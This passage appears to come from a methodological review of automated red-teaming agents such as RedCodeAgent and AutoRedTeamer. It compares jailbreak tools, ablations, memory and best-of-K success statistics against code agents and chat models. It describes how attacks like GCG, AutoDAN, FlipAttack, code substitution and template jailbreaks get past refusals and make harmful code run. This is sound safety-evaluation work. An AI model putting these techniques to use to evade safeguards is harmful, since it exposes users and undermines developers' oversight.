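| AmpleGCG | 41.11% | 32.59% | 26.30% |
| FlipAttack | 38.02% | 19.63% | 42.35% |
| AutoDAN | 29.26% | 27.65% | 43.09% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.47% | 7.53% | 20.00% |

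Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to the need for working code, which the older tools do nothing to ensure. This fits AdvPrompter's results well. Its additions left the refusal rate unchanged, while execution failures rose by 9 points and successes fell by 9.

It doesn't fit AmpleGCG, which was built to get past refusals but whose additions more than doubled the refusal rate and slightly reduced execution failures. The 2024 RedCode experiments had already found a milder effect of this kind, with some agents refusing more often when a persuasive opening was added to a request to run code. Disguising a request can draw attention to it when the target would otherwise have carried it out.

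With AutoDAN, refusals and execution failures each rose by about 13 points. In an example from Guo's team, AutoDAN recast a request to write and run a script as a piece of hypothetical writing to revise in a character's voice. OpenCodeInterpreter replied that it could help only with computer science, apparently because it no longer recognised the request as programming. The judge recorded a refusal, though it had little to do with safety. A target that complied with the new request might still have described the script without running anything.

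FlipAttack was the clearest case in which fewer refusals did not lead to more successful attacks. On RedCode-Gen, it lowered OpenCodeInterpreter's refusal rate from 90% to 77%, but none of its attacks succeeded. The model is small and may have failed to follow the task while unscrambling the request.

The test was also hard for the tools. Guo's team used only AmpleGCG's first candidate, although the method was designed to produce many. GCG optimised its additions on a different model from the target's. Its success rate on one risk scenario ranged from 17% to 43% depending on which opening words it tried to elicit from the target, a setting that had little to do with the task. Retries raised the success rates of all four tools that Guo's team tried them with, but none matched RedCodeAgent's.

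In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly measured the gap between compliance and working code. They gave code agents built on seven models 182 malware requests from RMCBench, apparently the same ones that Guo's team used. On average, the agents complied with 61% of the requests. The output was harmful for 58% of the requests, free of syntax errors for 52%, and ran from start to finish for 27%. Some programs may have failed because the test environment restricted network access. Still, fewer than half of the requests that the agents complied with led to a program that ran, and checking only for refusal phrases would have missed this.

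The problem also occurs outside code. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then applied eight jailbreaks. Because the questions had known answers, they could check whether the models still answered correctly once they stopped refusing. Every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax.

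More capable models seem to lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The loss shrank as the models became more capable, and Opus 4.6, at its highest level of reasoning effort, lost very little under nearly all the attacks. The tests used harmless biology questions, not agent tasks, and most of the jailbreaks would not have got past the safeguards on deployed products. Even so, the result suggests that some of the execution failures on OpenCodeInterpreter happened because it is a small, weak model. A stronger target might understand an awkwardly rewritten request and either carry it out correctly or refuse.

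### Four programming languages

The main experiments used Python, the language in which code agents of that period worked best. To check that the result was not specific to Python, Guo's team chose six of the 27 RedCode-Exec scenarios (180 cases), had language models translate them into C, C++ and Java, and checked each translation by hand. All six scenarios involve file operations, such as copying, reading or deleting sensitive files, and the team could use the same scripts to judge success in every language.

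| Language | Original prompts | AmpleGCG | AutoDAN | RedCodeAgent | Gain over original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 73.33% | 72.78% | 73.33% | 89.44% | 16.1 |
| C | 73.33% | 78.89% | 16.67% | 81.67% | 8.3 |
| C++ | 69.44% | 68.89% | 35.56% | 85.56% | 16.1 |
| Java | 74.44% | 74.45% | 63.89% | 80.00% | 5.6 |

RedCodeAgent did best in all four languages, but its margins in C and Java were small. In Java, it succeeded on 144 cases, compared with 134 for the original prompts. In C, it succeeded on 147, five more than AmpleGCG alone. AutoDAN matched the original prompts in Python but performed very poorly in C, so a tool's results in one language are a poor predictor of its results in another.

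The six scenarios are also easier than the full suite. The original Python prompts succeeded 73% of the time on these six, compared with 55% or 57% across all 27 scenarios. The test therefore shows that RedCodeAgent can work in other languages on tasks that targets often carry out when given the original prompts. It doesn't cover malware or the subtler software flaws that make up nearly half of RedCode-Exec.

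### Cursor, Codeium and MetaGPT

Guo and colleagues also tested two commercial coding assistants, Cursor and Codeium, in versions from about 2024. They used Cursor's "cursor-small" model and Codeium's "Base Model", so neither result applies to the strongest model a customer could have chosen. They also tested MetaGPT, a multi-model framework.

| Target | Success, original prompts | Success, RedCodeAgent's prompts | Gain (points) | Refused, original prompts | Refused, RedCodeAgent's prompts |
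|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 62.60% | 72.72% | 10.1 | 7.03% | 4.07% |
| Codeium | 60.98% | 69.88% | 8.9 | 5.93% | 4.32% |
| MetaGPT | 24.98% | 45.62% | 20.6 | 2.47% | 0.12% |

Guo's team tested Cursor and Codeium with prompts that RedCodeAgent had already optimised in the main experiments. They submitted these prompts with partly automated scripts because neither product had an interface through which a program could send it requests. RedCodeAgent never saw how the two assistants responded, so it could not change tools after a failure. These transfer attacks therefore don't measure how well RedCodeAgent adapts to a commercial product. Guo's team doesn't make clear whether MetaGPT received the same ready-made prompts.

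The Cursor and Codeium results in effect compare two fixed suites, the original 810 prompts and a version that RedCodeAgent had improved. If each case got one prompt, as in the original suite, then unlike in the main experiments, extra attempts on the assistants can't explain the 9- or 10-point difference. However, RedCodeAgent had already refined the improved prompts through repeated trial and error on another agent.

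A developer could therefore run the attacker once, keep the prompts that worked, and use them as a harder regression test. The gains were about half as large as those from live attacks on the same 810 cases, but the targets differed, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much the attacker loses by not seeing the replies.

These three targets refused few of the original prompts, and most of the gains came from fewer execution failures. On MetaGPT, execution failures fell from about 73% of cases to 54%, which accounts for 18 of the 21 points gained. RedCodeAgent's version of a prompt is often more specific than the original. In one example from Guo's team, it replaced a general description of a dangerous command with the exact line to add to a file. Such a change may help a target complete the task even if it would not have refused the original prompt. MetaGPT still failed on more than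 half of the cases, but very few of those failures were refusals.

### AutoRedTeamer on HarmBench

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer on chat models, using 240 HarmBench prompts as goals. They switched off the part of the system that writes new test cases, so every method pursued the same goals. They mainly compared AutoRedTeamer with PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies but has no other attack tools to choose from. They also tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an agent that develops its own jailbreak strategies, and several fixed templates. The strongest template overall was written by a human expert known as Pliny the Prompter.

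| Target and year | AutoRedTeamer | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Pliny template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

AutoRedTeamer beat PAIR on every target. On Llama-3.1-70B, it used 14 model calls per test case compared with PAIR's 26, so more attempts during the test can't explain the difference. A stronger attacking model doesn't seem to explain it either, since PAIR used GPT-4o while AutoRedTeamer's selection ran on Mixtral-8x22B, an open model. But AutoRedTeamer could use the methods it was competing with, because its toolbox included PAIR and the Pliny template along with ten other tools.

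AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o and equally well on Mixtral, but it needed about 60,000 queries to develop its strategies beforehand, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer. AutoRedTeamer's most striking result was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because most other methods barely worked on that model. It succeeded on about 67 of the 240 prompts, compared with about 34 for the Pliny template.

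Zhou's team gives no success rate for the original HarmBench prompts with no attack applied, so the table can't show how much AutoRedTeamer adds to the fixed suite. The nearest substitute is the Pliny template, which wraps every prompt in the same text. AutoRedTeamer's lead over it ranges from 5 points on Mixtral to 32 on GPT-4o. AutoRedTeamer had also been exposed to part of the benchmark in advance, because it tested its new tools on a subset of HarmBench before adding them.

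Another result from the same paper weakens the case for choosing tools prompt by prompt. Zhou's team took ten of the most successful tool combinations from AutoRedTeamer's memory and tested each one separately on HarmBench, against Llama-3.1-70B. The best combined the Pliny template with ArtPrompt, a tool that draws sensitive words using keyboard characters. This pair succeeded 83% of the time when used on every prompt, compared with 82% for the full system. The 83% is slightly inflated because the pair was picked as the best of ten on the test prompts. Still, once the attacker had found a pair that suited this target, choosing tools for each prompt seems to have added nothing. A tester could have applied the pair to the whole suite and saved the result as a new fixed suite.

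### New prompts against AIR-Bench

Zhou's team obtained a much larger gain in its second experiment, which it presents as a comparison with a static suite. AutoRedTeamer received only the names of the 314 risk categories behind AIR-Bench 2024. It wrote its own test cases for each category, applied its tools, and refined the results. On Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, AIR-Bench's prompts had a success rate of 0.21, compared with 0.90 for AutoRedTeamer's. The same evaluator judged both sets of prompts.

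Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus draft AIR-Bench's prompts, which human experts then revised, typically over two or three rounds. The suite also has some attack tools built in. GPT-4o produced extra versions of the prompts that used uncommon dialects or appealed to authority, because earlier research had found that such changes made models more likely to comply. Several researchers worked on both AIR-Bench and AutoRedTeamer, so AutoRedTeamer was at least not compared with a rival team's neglected baseline.

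The comparison is difficult because the two sets of prompts contain different requests, and AutoRedTeamer could change its goals during the run. When a test case kept failing, the system could replace it with a new one modelled on cases that had worked. A separate check kept the new cases relevant to the category, but a relevant request can be far less harmful than the one it replaces. In a category such as fraud, a model might refuse to write a message that impersonates a particular bank, yet agree to describe how such messages usually look.

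Replacement could produce a large gain even if the new prompts were no milder and the tools did nothing. Suppose that a target complies with 21% of all prompts of a certain kind. A tester sends 100 of them, keeps the ones that work, replaces the rest with fresh prompts of the same kind, and repeats. After *n* rounds, the expected share of successful prompts in the set is

1 − (1 − 0.21)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 0.21 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten rounds would be 0.905, almost exactly the rate that Zhou's team reports. AutoRedTeamer also revised failed prompts and applied attack tools to them, so its attempts weren't all independent repeats. But its success rate rose over up to 20 rounds of refinement, as it would whether the gain came from repeated attempts or from better attacks. We therefore can't tell how much the tools contributed to the increase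 from 0.21 to 0.90.

The two figures also measure different things. AIR-Bench's 0.21 estimates how often Llama-3-8B complies with a set of harmful requests that were fixed before testing. AutoRedTeamer's 0.90 measures how often a persistent search finds a request in the category that the model will fulfil. A developer who wants to know whether a determined user could get harmful output on a given subject would learn more from the second figure. The difference does not show that the model became four times as dangerous under attack, or that AIR-Bench missed three-quarters of the model's failures.

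A fairer test would give AutoRedTeamer the AIR-Bench prompts as its goals and forbid it to replace them, as in the HarmBench experiment. Alternatively, Zhou's team could compare AutoRedTeamer's test cases before and after it applied any tools, and have people rate how harmful each request is without knowing which version they are reading. If the final requests were as harmful as the first drafts but succeeded far more often, the improvement would have to come from the attack rather than from easier goals.

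## What changes with the number and kind of tools

RedCodeAgent had five attack tools in its main experiments. To test how much the number of tools matters, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker between one and eight tools and ran each version against OpenCodeInterpreter on the 810 RedCode-Exec cases.

| Attack tools | Added at this step | Success | Change (points) | Refused | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
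| None (fixed suite) | | 55.46% | | 14.70% | 29.84% |
| 1 | GCG | 65.68% | +10.2 | 3.70% | 30.62% |
| 2 | Code substitution | 70.28% | +4.6 | 7.50% | 22.22% |
| 5 | AmpleGCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter | 72.47% | +2.2 | 7.53% | 20.00% |
| 7 | Role-play, templates | 71.83% | −0.6 | 7.53% | 20.64% |
| 8 | FlipAttack | 69.04% | −2.8 | 6.06% | 24.90% |

The success rate rose by 17 points from the fixed suite to five tools. About 60% of that gain came with the first tool, 27% with code substitution, and 13% with the next three tools combined.

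The first step, however, adds both GCG and the agent itself, with its memory, feedback after each failure, extra attempts and freedom to reword the prompt. A single attempt with GCG succeeded on 54.69% of cases, slightly fewer than the original prompts did, so GCG probably accounts for only part of the 10 points. Testing an agent with no attack tools, which could only reword the prompt and try again, would separate the two effects, but the ablation did not include one.

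GCG and code substitution seem to have helped in different ways. When the agent had only GCG, the target refused far less often, but execution failures stayed at about 30%. Adding code substitution cut execution failures by 8 points, although refusals rose by 4. This fits the tools' design, since only code substitution changes the program itself.

Guo's team added the tools in only one order, so the percentages don't measure how useful each tool is. If code substitution had come first, it would have received the credit for every case that both tools could solve, and GCG would have looked less useful.

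### Which differences are larger than chance

A success rate measured on 810 cases is partly a matter of luck. The standard error estimates how much it would typically vary from one sample of cases to another. For a success rate *p* on *n* cases, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7247 × 0.2753 / 810) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points for the five-tool version. The eight-tool version has almost the same standard error. For a difference between two independent samples, the errors combine as √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. The drop of 3.4 points from five tools to eight is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two before they rule out chance.

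| Comparison | Difference (points) | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite to 1 tool | +10.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 tool to 2 | +4.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 tools to 5 | +2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 tools to 7 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 7 tools to 8 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 tools to 8 | −3.4 | 1.5 |

Only the first step is clearly larger than chance, and the second is borderline. After that, the results level off. Guo and colleagues describe a slight drop beyond five tools, but the experiment doesn't establish one. They suggest that the attacker was saturated and the new tools were weak, which may be right.

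A more sensitive, case-by-case comparison might detect a difference between the five-tool and eight-tool versions. Every version attacked the same 810 cases, so this comparison would remove the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others. The eight-tool version succeeded on 28 fewer cases than the five-tool version. If the two versions had different outcomes on fewer than about 200 cases, that net loss would be about two standard errors or more (28/√200 ≈ 2.0). The published totals don't include the number of cases with different outcomes.

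The small differences are also less convincing because the 810 cases consist of 27 scenarios with 30 similar cases each, so they provide less information about new scenarios than 810 unrelated cases would. If results within a scenario had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would double to about 3.1 points.

The attacker's results also vary between runs. Guo's team reports results for the seven-tool version twice, in this ablation and in a test of the memory, apparently with the same settings. It succeeded on 71.83% of cases in one and 69.64% in the other. That 2.2-point gap is as large as the combined gain from the third, fourth and fifth tools.

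A tester would need about 2,750 independent cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3.4 points. That is equivalent to running the suite three or four times with each toolbox.

### Why each new tool adds less

Diminishing returns are what one would expect even if every tool were equally good. Suppose that tool *i* succeeds on a share *pᵢ* of cases, that the tools succeed or fail independently of each other, and that the attacker tries them all. A case survives only if every tool fails, which happens with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). The share of cases on which at least one tool works is therefore

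1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

A new tool can help only with the cases that are still unsolved, so its gain is its success rate multiplied by the share of cases that remain. If every tool succeeds on half of all cases, the total rises from 50% with one tool to 75% with two, 87.5% with three and 94% with four. The fourth tool adds only about 6 points, even though it is as good as the first.

Real tools usually add less than this because they tend to succeed on the same cases. Take three imaginary tools and ten cases:

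| Cases | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Works | Works | Fails |
| 6 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 7 and 8 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 9 and 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Tool A succeeds on 60% of cases and Tool B on 50%. Together they still reach only 60%, because B solves nothing that A doesn't. If their successes were independent, they would reach 80%. Tool C succeeds on only 20% of cases, but A and C together reach 80%. A tester who ranked the tools by their individual success rates would choose A and B and miss the 20% of cases that only C solves.

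The same table shows why order matters in an ablation. If the tester adds A before B, A gets credit for 60 points and B for none. In the opposite order, B gets 50 and A gets 10. Averaging over many orders would give a fairer figure. Removing one tool at a time from the full set takes fewer runs, but it can make two interchangeable tools both appear to add nothing.

The tools in RedCodeAgent's toolbox succeed on many of the same cases. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, the original prompts, GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and AutoDAN each succeeded on between 29% and 55% of cases. If their successes were independent, at least one of the five would succeed on about 95% of cases, but Guo's team found that at least one succeeded on 68.64%.

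Differences in difficulty could explain a gap of this size even if the tools had nothing in common. Suppose that half the cases are easy and half are hard, and that each tool has a 90% chance of solving an easy case and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. Each tool then solves 50% of the cases on average. Five such tools together would solve nearly all the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones, for a total of about 70%. The simple formula, which ignores differences in difficulty, gives 97%.

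Some of RedCodeAgent's tools are also closely related. AmpleGCG was trained on GCG's successful outputs, so it is likely to work on many of the same cases. Code substitution works differently from the rest, which may be why it added more on its own than the next three tools did together, but the chance variation is too large for us to be sure.

*AutoRISE (2026)* reports a similar limit in a library of templates. In a 30-cycle run against GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, an agent could write new templates and adjust their settings but could not write programs that build prompts. The agent's success rate peaked at 67% to 75%. Each new template made the prompts more varied for only one or two cycles, and variety levelled off at about the same value however many the agent added. The model that turned the templates into prompts kept producing texts with similar meanings. This was one run, but it illustrates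 how a library can grow without giving the attacker many new ways to succeed.

### When extra tools get in the way

Adding a tool can reduce the number of cases solved when the attempt budget is limited, because each attempt with a weak tool leaves one fewer for a strong tool. This can't happen if the attacker tries every tool separately on every case.

In the imaginary example, suppose the attacker can try only two tools per case and picks them at random. The three possible pairs solve 60%, 70% and 80% of the cases, for an average of 70%. If two tools that never work are added, most of the ten possible pairs include a useless tool, and the average falls to 47%. An attacker that knew which tools were best would still choose A and C and solve 80%. How much extra tools lower the solve rate therefore depends on how well the attacker chooses.

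Zhou and colleagues found that choosing tools badly can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. When AutoRedTeamer chose among its tools at random, it succeeded on 12% of HarmBench prompts against GPT-4o. Two of those tools scored far higher against the same model when used alone, the Pliny template at 37% and ArtPrompt at 39%. The random version also made more model calls per case than the full system, 20 compared with 16, so its low score was not due to a lack of attempts. AutoRedTeamer often applies several tools to the same prompt, so a badly chosen tool may have undone another's work as well as using up an attempt.

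RedCodeAgent's limit of 35 iterations was probably enough to try eight tools, since trying each one and then querying the target takes 16 actions in total. But the attacker usually stopped much earlier. With five tools, many of its failed runs ended after eight to ten actions, about enough to try each tool once.

With seven tools, the average run length rose only from 3.60 to 3.72 actions. Roughly 30% of the seven-tool runs failed. If the attacker had tried both new tools in each of those runs, at two actions per tool, the average should have risen by more than one action. The attacker therefore seems to have stopped in many cases before trying every tool. Guo's team instructs it to save time, which may encourage this.

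FlipAttack may also have hurt results directly. When it was added to the toolbox, refusals fell slightly, but execution failures rose by 4 points. When FlipAttack was used alone, 42% of its attempts ended in execution failure. The attacker may have used some of its attempts on prompts that the target accepted but could not unscramble.

An attacker can also make the opposite mistake and settle on one tool too early. *LoopTrap (2026)* describes an attacker that interferes with how agents decide when to stop. When the researchers made it always use the strategy with the best expected result, its success rate fell by 6.1 points. It settled on a single strategy within a few episodes and never found alternatives for the tasks where that strategy failed.

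One remedy is to keep a large library but show the attacker only part of it. *Agent Against Agent (2026)* tests this with PIMiner, a system for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the target reads). Its router filters out strategies irrelevant to the current case. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as attackers, the router shortened their input without lowering their success rate. The removed strategies therefore contributed little in those cases, even though removing the whole library lowered the success rate.

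### What the toolbox contains

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of AutoRedTeamer's library against Llama-3.1-70B. The success rate was 0.75 with only the four attacks supplied by people, 0.78 with only the eight the system wrote itself, and 0.82 with all twelve. The last figure is from the results table and matches the main HarmBench experiment, but the paper's text gives 0.86.

Tripling the human library added 7 points. If this ablation used the same 240 prompts as the main experiment, that gain is about 1.9 standard errors, and the 4-point advantage over the machine-written library is about 1.1. The system's own attacks seem to have substituted well for the human ones, but it is less clear that the two sets complement each other.

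Overlap seems to limit this toolbox too. Three of the four human attacks, the Pliny template, PAIR and ArtPrompt, succeeded alone on 63%, 60% and 40% of prompts. If their successes were independent, those three would together cover 91% of prompts, but the attacker reached only 75% with all four. Unlike RedCodeAgent's count of cases solved by any tool, the 75% also depends on which tools the attacker chose, so some of the shortfall may come from tools it didn't try.

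Shukla and colleagues ran a larger test of how a library's content affects results, using bandit algorithms to choose among 70 jailbreaks for attacking 15 chat models. They ranked the jailbreaks by average success across all the models, then removed the best ones in stages. When only the ten worst remained, several algorithms still succeeded on about half the prompts, while random choice succeeded on about 20%.

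Without a jailbreak, the harmful prompts had an average success rate of about 44%. Choosing well from ten poor jailbreaks was therefore only slightly better than using none, and choosing at random was much worse. A toolbox can be so weak that it mainly makes prompts fail that would have worked without it. Zhang and colleagues also note that RedEvoAgent's performance depends on how strong and varied its tools are.

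Shukla's team then looked at libraries with few good jailbreaks. Of the 70 jailbreaks, 16 had an average success rate of at least 60%. The team kept the others and varied how many of these 16 to include, choosing them at random. The algorithms did about equally well with all 16, a few, or none.

A jailbreak with a low average success rate can still be the best choice for a particular model, which probably explains this result. Against the open model gpt-oss-20b, one of the three strongest jailbreaks overall succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling found less obvious choices and reached 49%. A large library is more likely to contain a tool that suits an unfamiliar target, but most of the other tools add little once the attacker has found it.

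RedCodeAgent's ablation could not show this benefit because it used only one target, OpenCodeInterpreter. Five tools may be enough for that agent but too few for a mixed group. Testing toolboxes of different sizes on several targets would show whether the plateau comes at the same number of tools for each.

Variety can also mean attacking through different routes. *OpenART* (2026) describes a system that changes both a target agent's instructions and the environment it works in. Changing several parts of the environment together worked better than changing the instructions or any single part of the environment. The attack budget was the same in each case, so extra attempts can't explain the advantage.

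*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) also argues for a varied set of attack skills, because no single skill dominated in its tests. That is weaker evidence, because a tool can have a success rate similar to another's and still be redundant, like tool B in the imaginary example. To show that a tool is needed, a tester has to find cases that only that tool solves.

A broad library of attacks helps even when agents invent new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents that developed attack algorithms did much better when the researchers gave them a wide range of earlier methods.

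### Memory and the attacker's model

Some parts of RedCodeAgent affected its success at least as much as the number of tools did.

| Version of RedCodeAgent | Success |
|---|---|
| Five tools, GPT-4o as attacker | 74.07% |
| Five tools, GPT-4o-mini as attacker (main version) | 72.47% |
| Five tools, cases in random order | 70.25% |
| One tool | 65.68% |
| Five tools, cases in random order, no memory | 61.23% |
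| Five tools, Llama-3.3-70B as attacker | 58.02% |
| Fixed suite, no attacker | 55.46% |

With the cases in the same random order, removing the memory lowered the success rate by 9.0 points, or about 3.8 standard errors. Going from one tool to five raised it by 6.8 points. The number of past successes that the attacker sees seems to matter much less. With seven tools, the success rate was 68.77% with one example, 69.64% with three and 70.49% with five. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that more examples help, but the whole range is smaller than the gap between their two seven-tool runs.

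The memory could help the attacker choose tools, or it could just provide examples of well-written prompts. Running the one-tool version without memory would help distinguish these explanations. With only GCG available, the attacker has little to choose between, so if removing the memory still caused a 9-point drop, the memory would be useful mostly for its examples.

AutoRedTeamer's memory is more closely tied to tool choice, because it records how often each tool and combination succeeds. Zhou and colleagues found that without this memory, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.43, while the number of model calls per case rose from 16 to 24. Extra attempts can't explain the advantage of the version with memory, since it made fewer calls.

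The choice of attacker model made the largest difference. RedCodeAgent did worse with Llama-3.3-70B and five tools than with GPT-4o-mini and one tool. The Llama version beat the fixed suite by only 2.6 points, about one standard error. More than a third of Llama's tool calls were malformed, so it often couldn't use much of the toolbox. It may also have written weaker prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two problems. GPT-4o made no malformed calls, but its 1.6-point lead over GPT-4o-mini could easily be due to chance. Once a model can call the tools reliably, a stronger one may add little with this toolbox, although all three models date from 2024.

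Software can repair some faulty calls. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent for penetration testing, which is breaking into computer systems with permission to find their weaknesses. In the paper's ablation runs, the agent hallucinated 16 of its 53 calls to a standard library of exploits, and a repair step fixed 10 of those. The agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with the repair step and 50 of 70 without it. A similar step might have reduced Llama's deficit without changing the model or the tools.

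## Separating tool choice from repeated attempts

A fixed suite makes one attempt per goal, while RedCodeAgent can keep trying and needs only one success. Under those rules, anyone who kept rewording a refused request would probably succeed on more goals than the suite, even without attack tools. The main objection to the results so far is that they may reflect repeated attempts more than good tool choice.

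### One-shot and best-of-K success

Best-of-K success can be far higher than one-shot success for the same attack. Suppose that each of K attempts succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. All K fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.05, the chance that at least one of K = 10 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The same attack on the same target therefore has a success rate of 5% if the tester counts each attempt separately, or about 40% if the tester counts any success within ten attempts.

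| Chance per attempt | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% |

Extra attempts help less when some goals are much harder than others. If half the goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half can't succeed, the one-shot rate is 5%, but ten attempts succeed on only 33% of goals. If 5% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, ten attempts still succeed on 5%. A tester therefore can't work out a best-of-K rate from a published one-shot rate, and has to run the extra attempts.

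### Comparing rates that count differently

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless for this reason. They compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Adding more patients would not fix such a trial, because the two numbers measure survival over different periods.

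Their main example is a 2023 comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. Huang and colleagues, who developed Generation Exploitation, reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. They ran GCG for 500 steps on each request but tested only the final string, with a single reply. For their own method, they collected 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge.

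If each reply to a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 replies would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova's team suggests that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produced during its search. This could make a large difference, since Liao and Sun nearly quadrupled GCG's successes on the smaller Llama 2 model by trying every candidate it generated.

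Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings made the model easier to attack. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts at every setting. The one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. At low temperatures, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. At higher temperatures, some prompts that had always failed gained a small chance of success, while others became less reliable. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but over 49 attempts, many of the prompts with a small chance of success worked at least once.

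The researchers also measured the success rate without attack tools. They sent 160 unmodified prompts from a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The 2024 study reported 31% for the same prompts with a single reply each. Its best jailbreak reached 88% on this model over about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%.

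The 83% came from a different judge, so it isn't directly comparable with the jailbreaks' scores, and Chouldechova's team doubts that many of the 160 prompts are harmful. The model dates from 2023, and a temperature of 2.0 is twice the highest setting in the original Generation Exploitation experiments. Text generated at such a high temperature also tends to lose coherence. This matters more for a program than for a chatbot's reply, because one wrong symbol may crash the program, so resampling at this temperature would probably work less well against a code agent. Still, the result shows why a jailbreak with 50 attempts should be compared with 50 plain requests. The researchers suggest a tougher comparison that randomly changes the prompt before each attempt.

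RedCodeAgent's target ran at temperature 0, so repeating the same prompt can't explain much of the agent's lead. But the agent also rewords its prompts, and each new wording is another chance to succeed. A deployed product may run at a higher temperature, where a user could get different replies by sending the same prompt again, so the agent's advantage over plain repetition could be smaller there.

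*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting both how many replies an attack uses while developing a prompt and how many count towards its score. For RedCodeAgent, these numbers are the same, because every reply from the target helps the agent choose its next step and any reply can end the run as a success.

### Several attempts with one tool

Guo and colleagues tried to answer the objection by giving four of the older attack tools extra attempts. Each tool could rewrite a prompt up to three times, with a new query after each rewrite. They ran this test against OpenCodeInterpreter on the 810 cases from RedCode-Exec.

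| Attack tool | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.69% | 59.14% | 4.5 |
| AmpleGCG | 41.11% | 47.16% | 6.1 |
| AdvPrompter | 46.42% | 58.15% | 11.7 |
| AutoDAN | 29.26% | 39.26% | 10.0 |

These gains are far smaller than they would be if the attempts were independent. At 54.69% per attempt, three independent attempts with GCG would succeed on 91% of cases. But GCG failed again on most cases where it had failed once. Repeating one tool is therefore a poor strategy against this target and doesn't explain RedCodeAgent's 72.47% success rate.

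The most useful comparison is between GCG with retries and the version of RedCodeAgent that had GCG as its only tool. The agent reached 65.68%, which was 6.5 points (about 2.7 standard errors) higher than GCG with retries. Since both used the same tool, choosing among tools can't explain the difference.

Some of the agent's lead probably came from the original prompt, which the agent tries before GCG. In another of Guo's experiments, either the original prompt or a single GCG attempt succeeded on 62.47% of cases, so trying one of each worked better than trying GCG three times. The agent's lead over that two-prompt script is smaller, at 3.2 points, or 26 cases. This is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The agent also had a memory, feedback and the freedom to reword its prompts.

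The retry test also allowed fewer attempts than the agent could make. Many of RedCodeAgent's failed runs were long enough for about five queries, so giving each older tool five attempts would have made the limits more equal. For GCG, though, the small gains from the first two retries suggest that two more would not have added much.

### Every tool on every case

A script that runs every tool is a stronger test, because it provides the benefit of variety without any tool selection. Guo and colleagues simulated such a script by combining the results of five methods and counting a case as a success if any method worked.

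| Methods included | Cases solved | Success | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 447 | 55.19% | |
| Add GCG | 506 | 62.47% | 59 |
| Add AmpleGCG | 518 | 63.95% | 12 |
| Add AdvPrompter | 541 | 66.79% | 23 |
| Add AutoDAN | 556 | 68.64% | 15 |
| RedCodeAgent | 587 | 72.47% | |

The script's five attempts achieved most of the agent's improvement over the original prompts. Compared with those prompts, RedCodeAgent solved 140 more cases in this experiment and the script solved 109 more. The agent solved 31 more cases than the script, a difference of 3.8 points.

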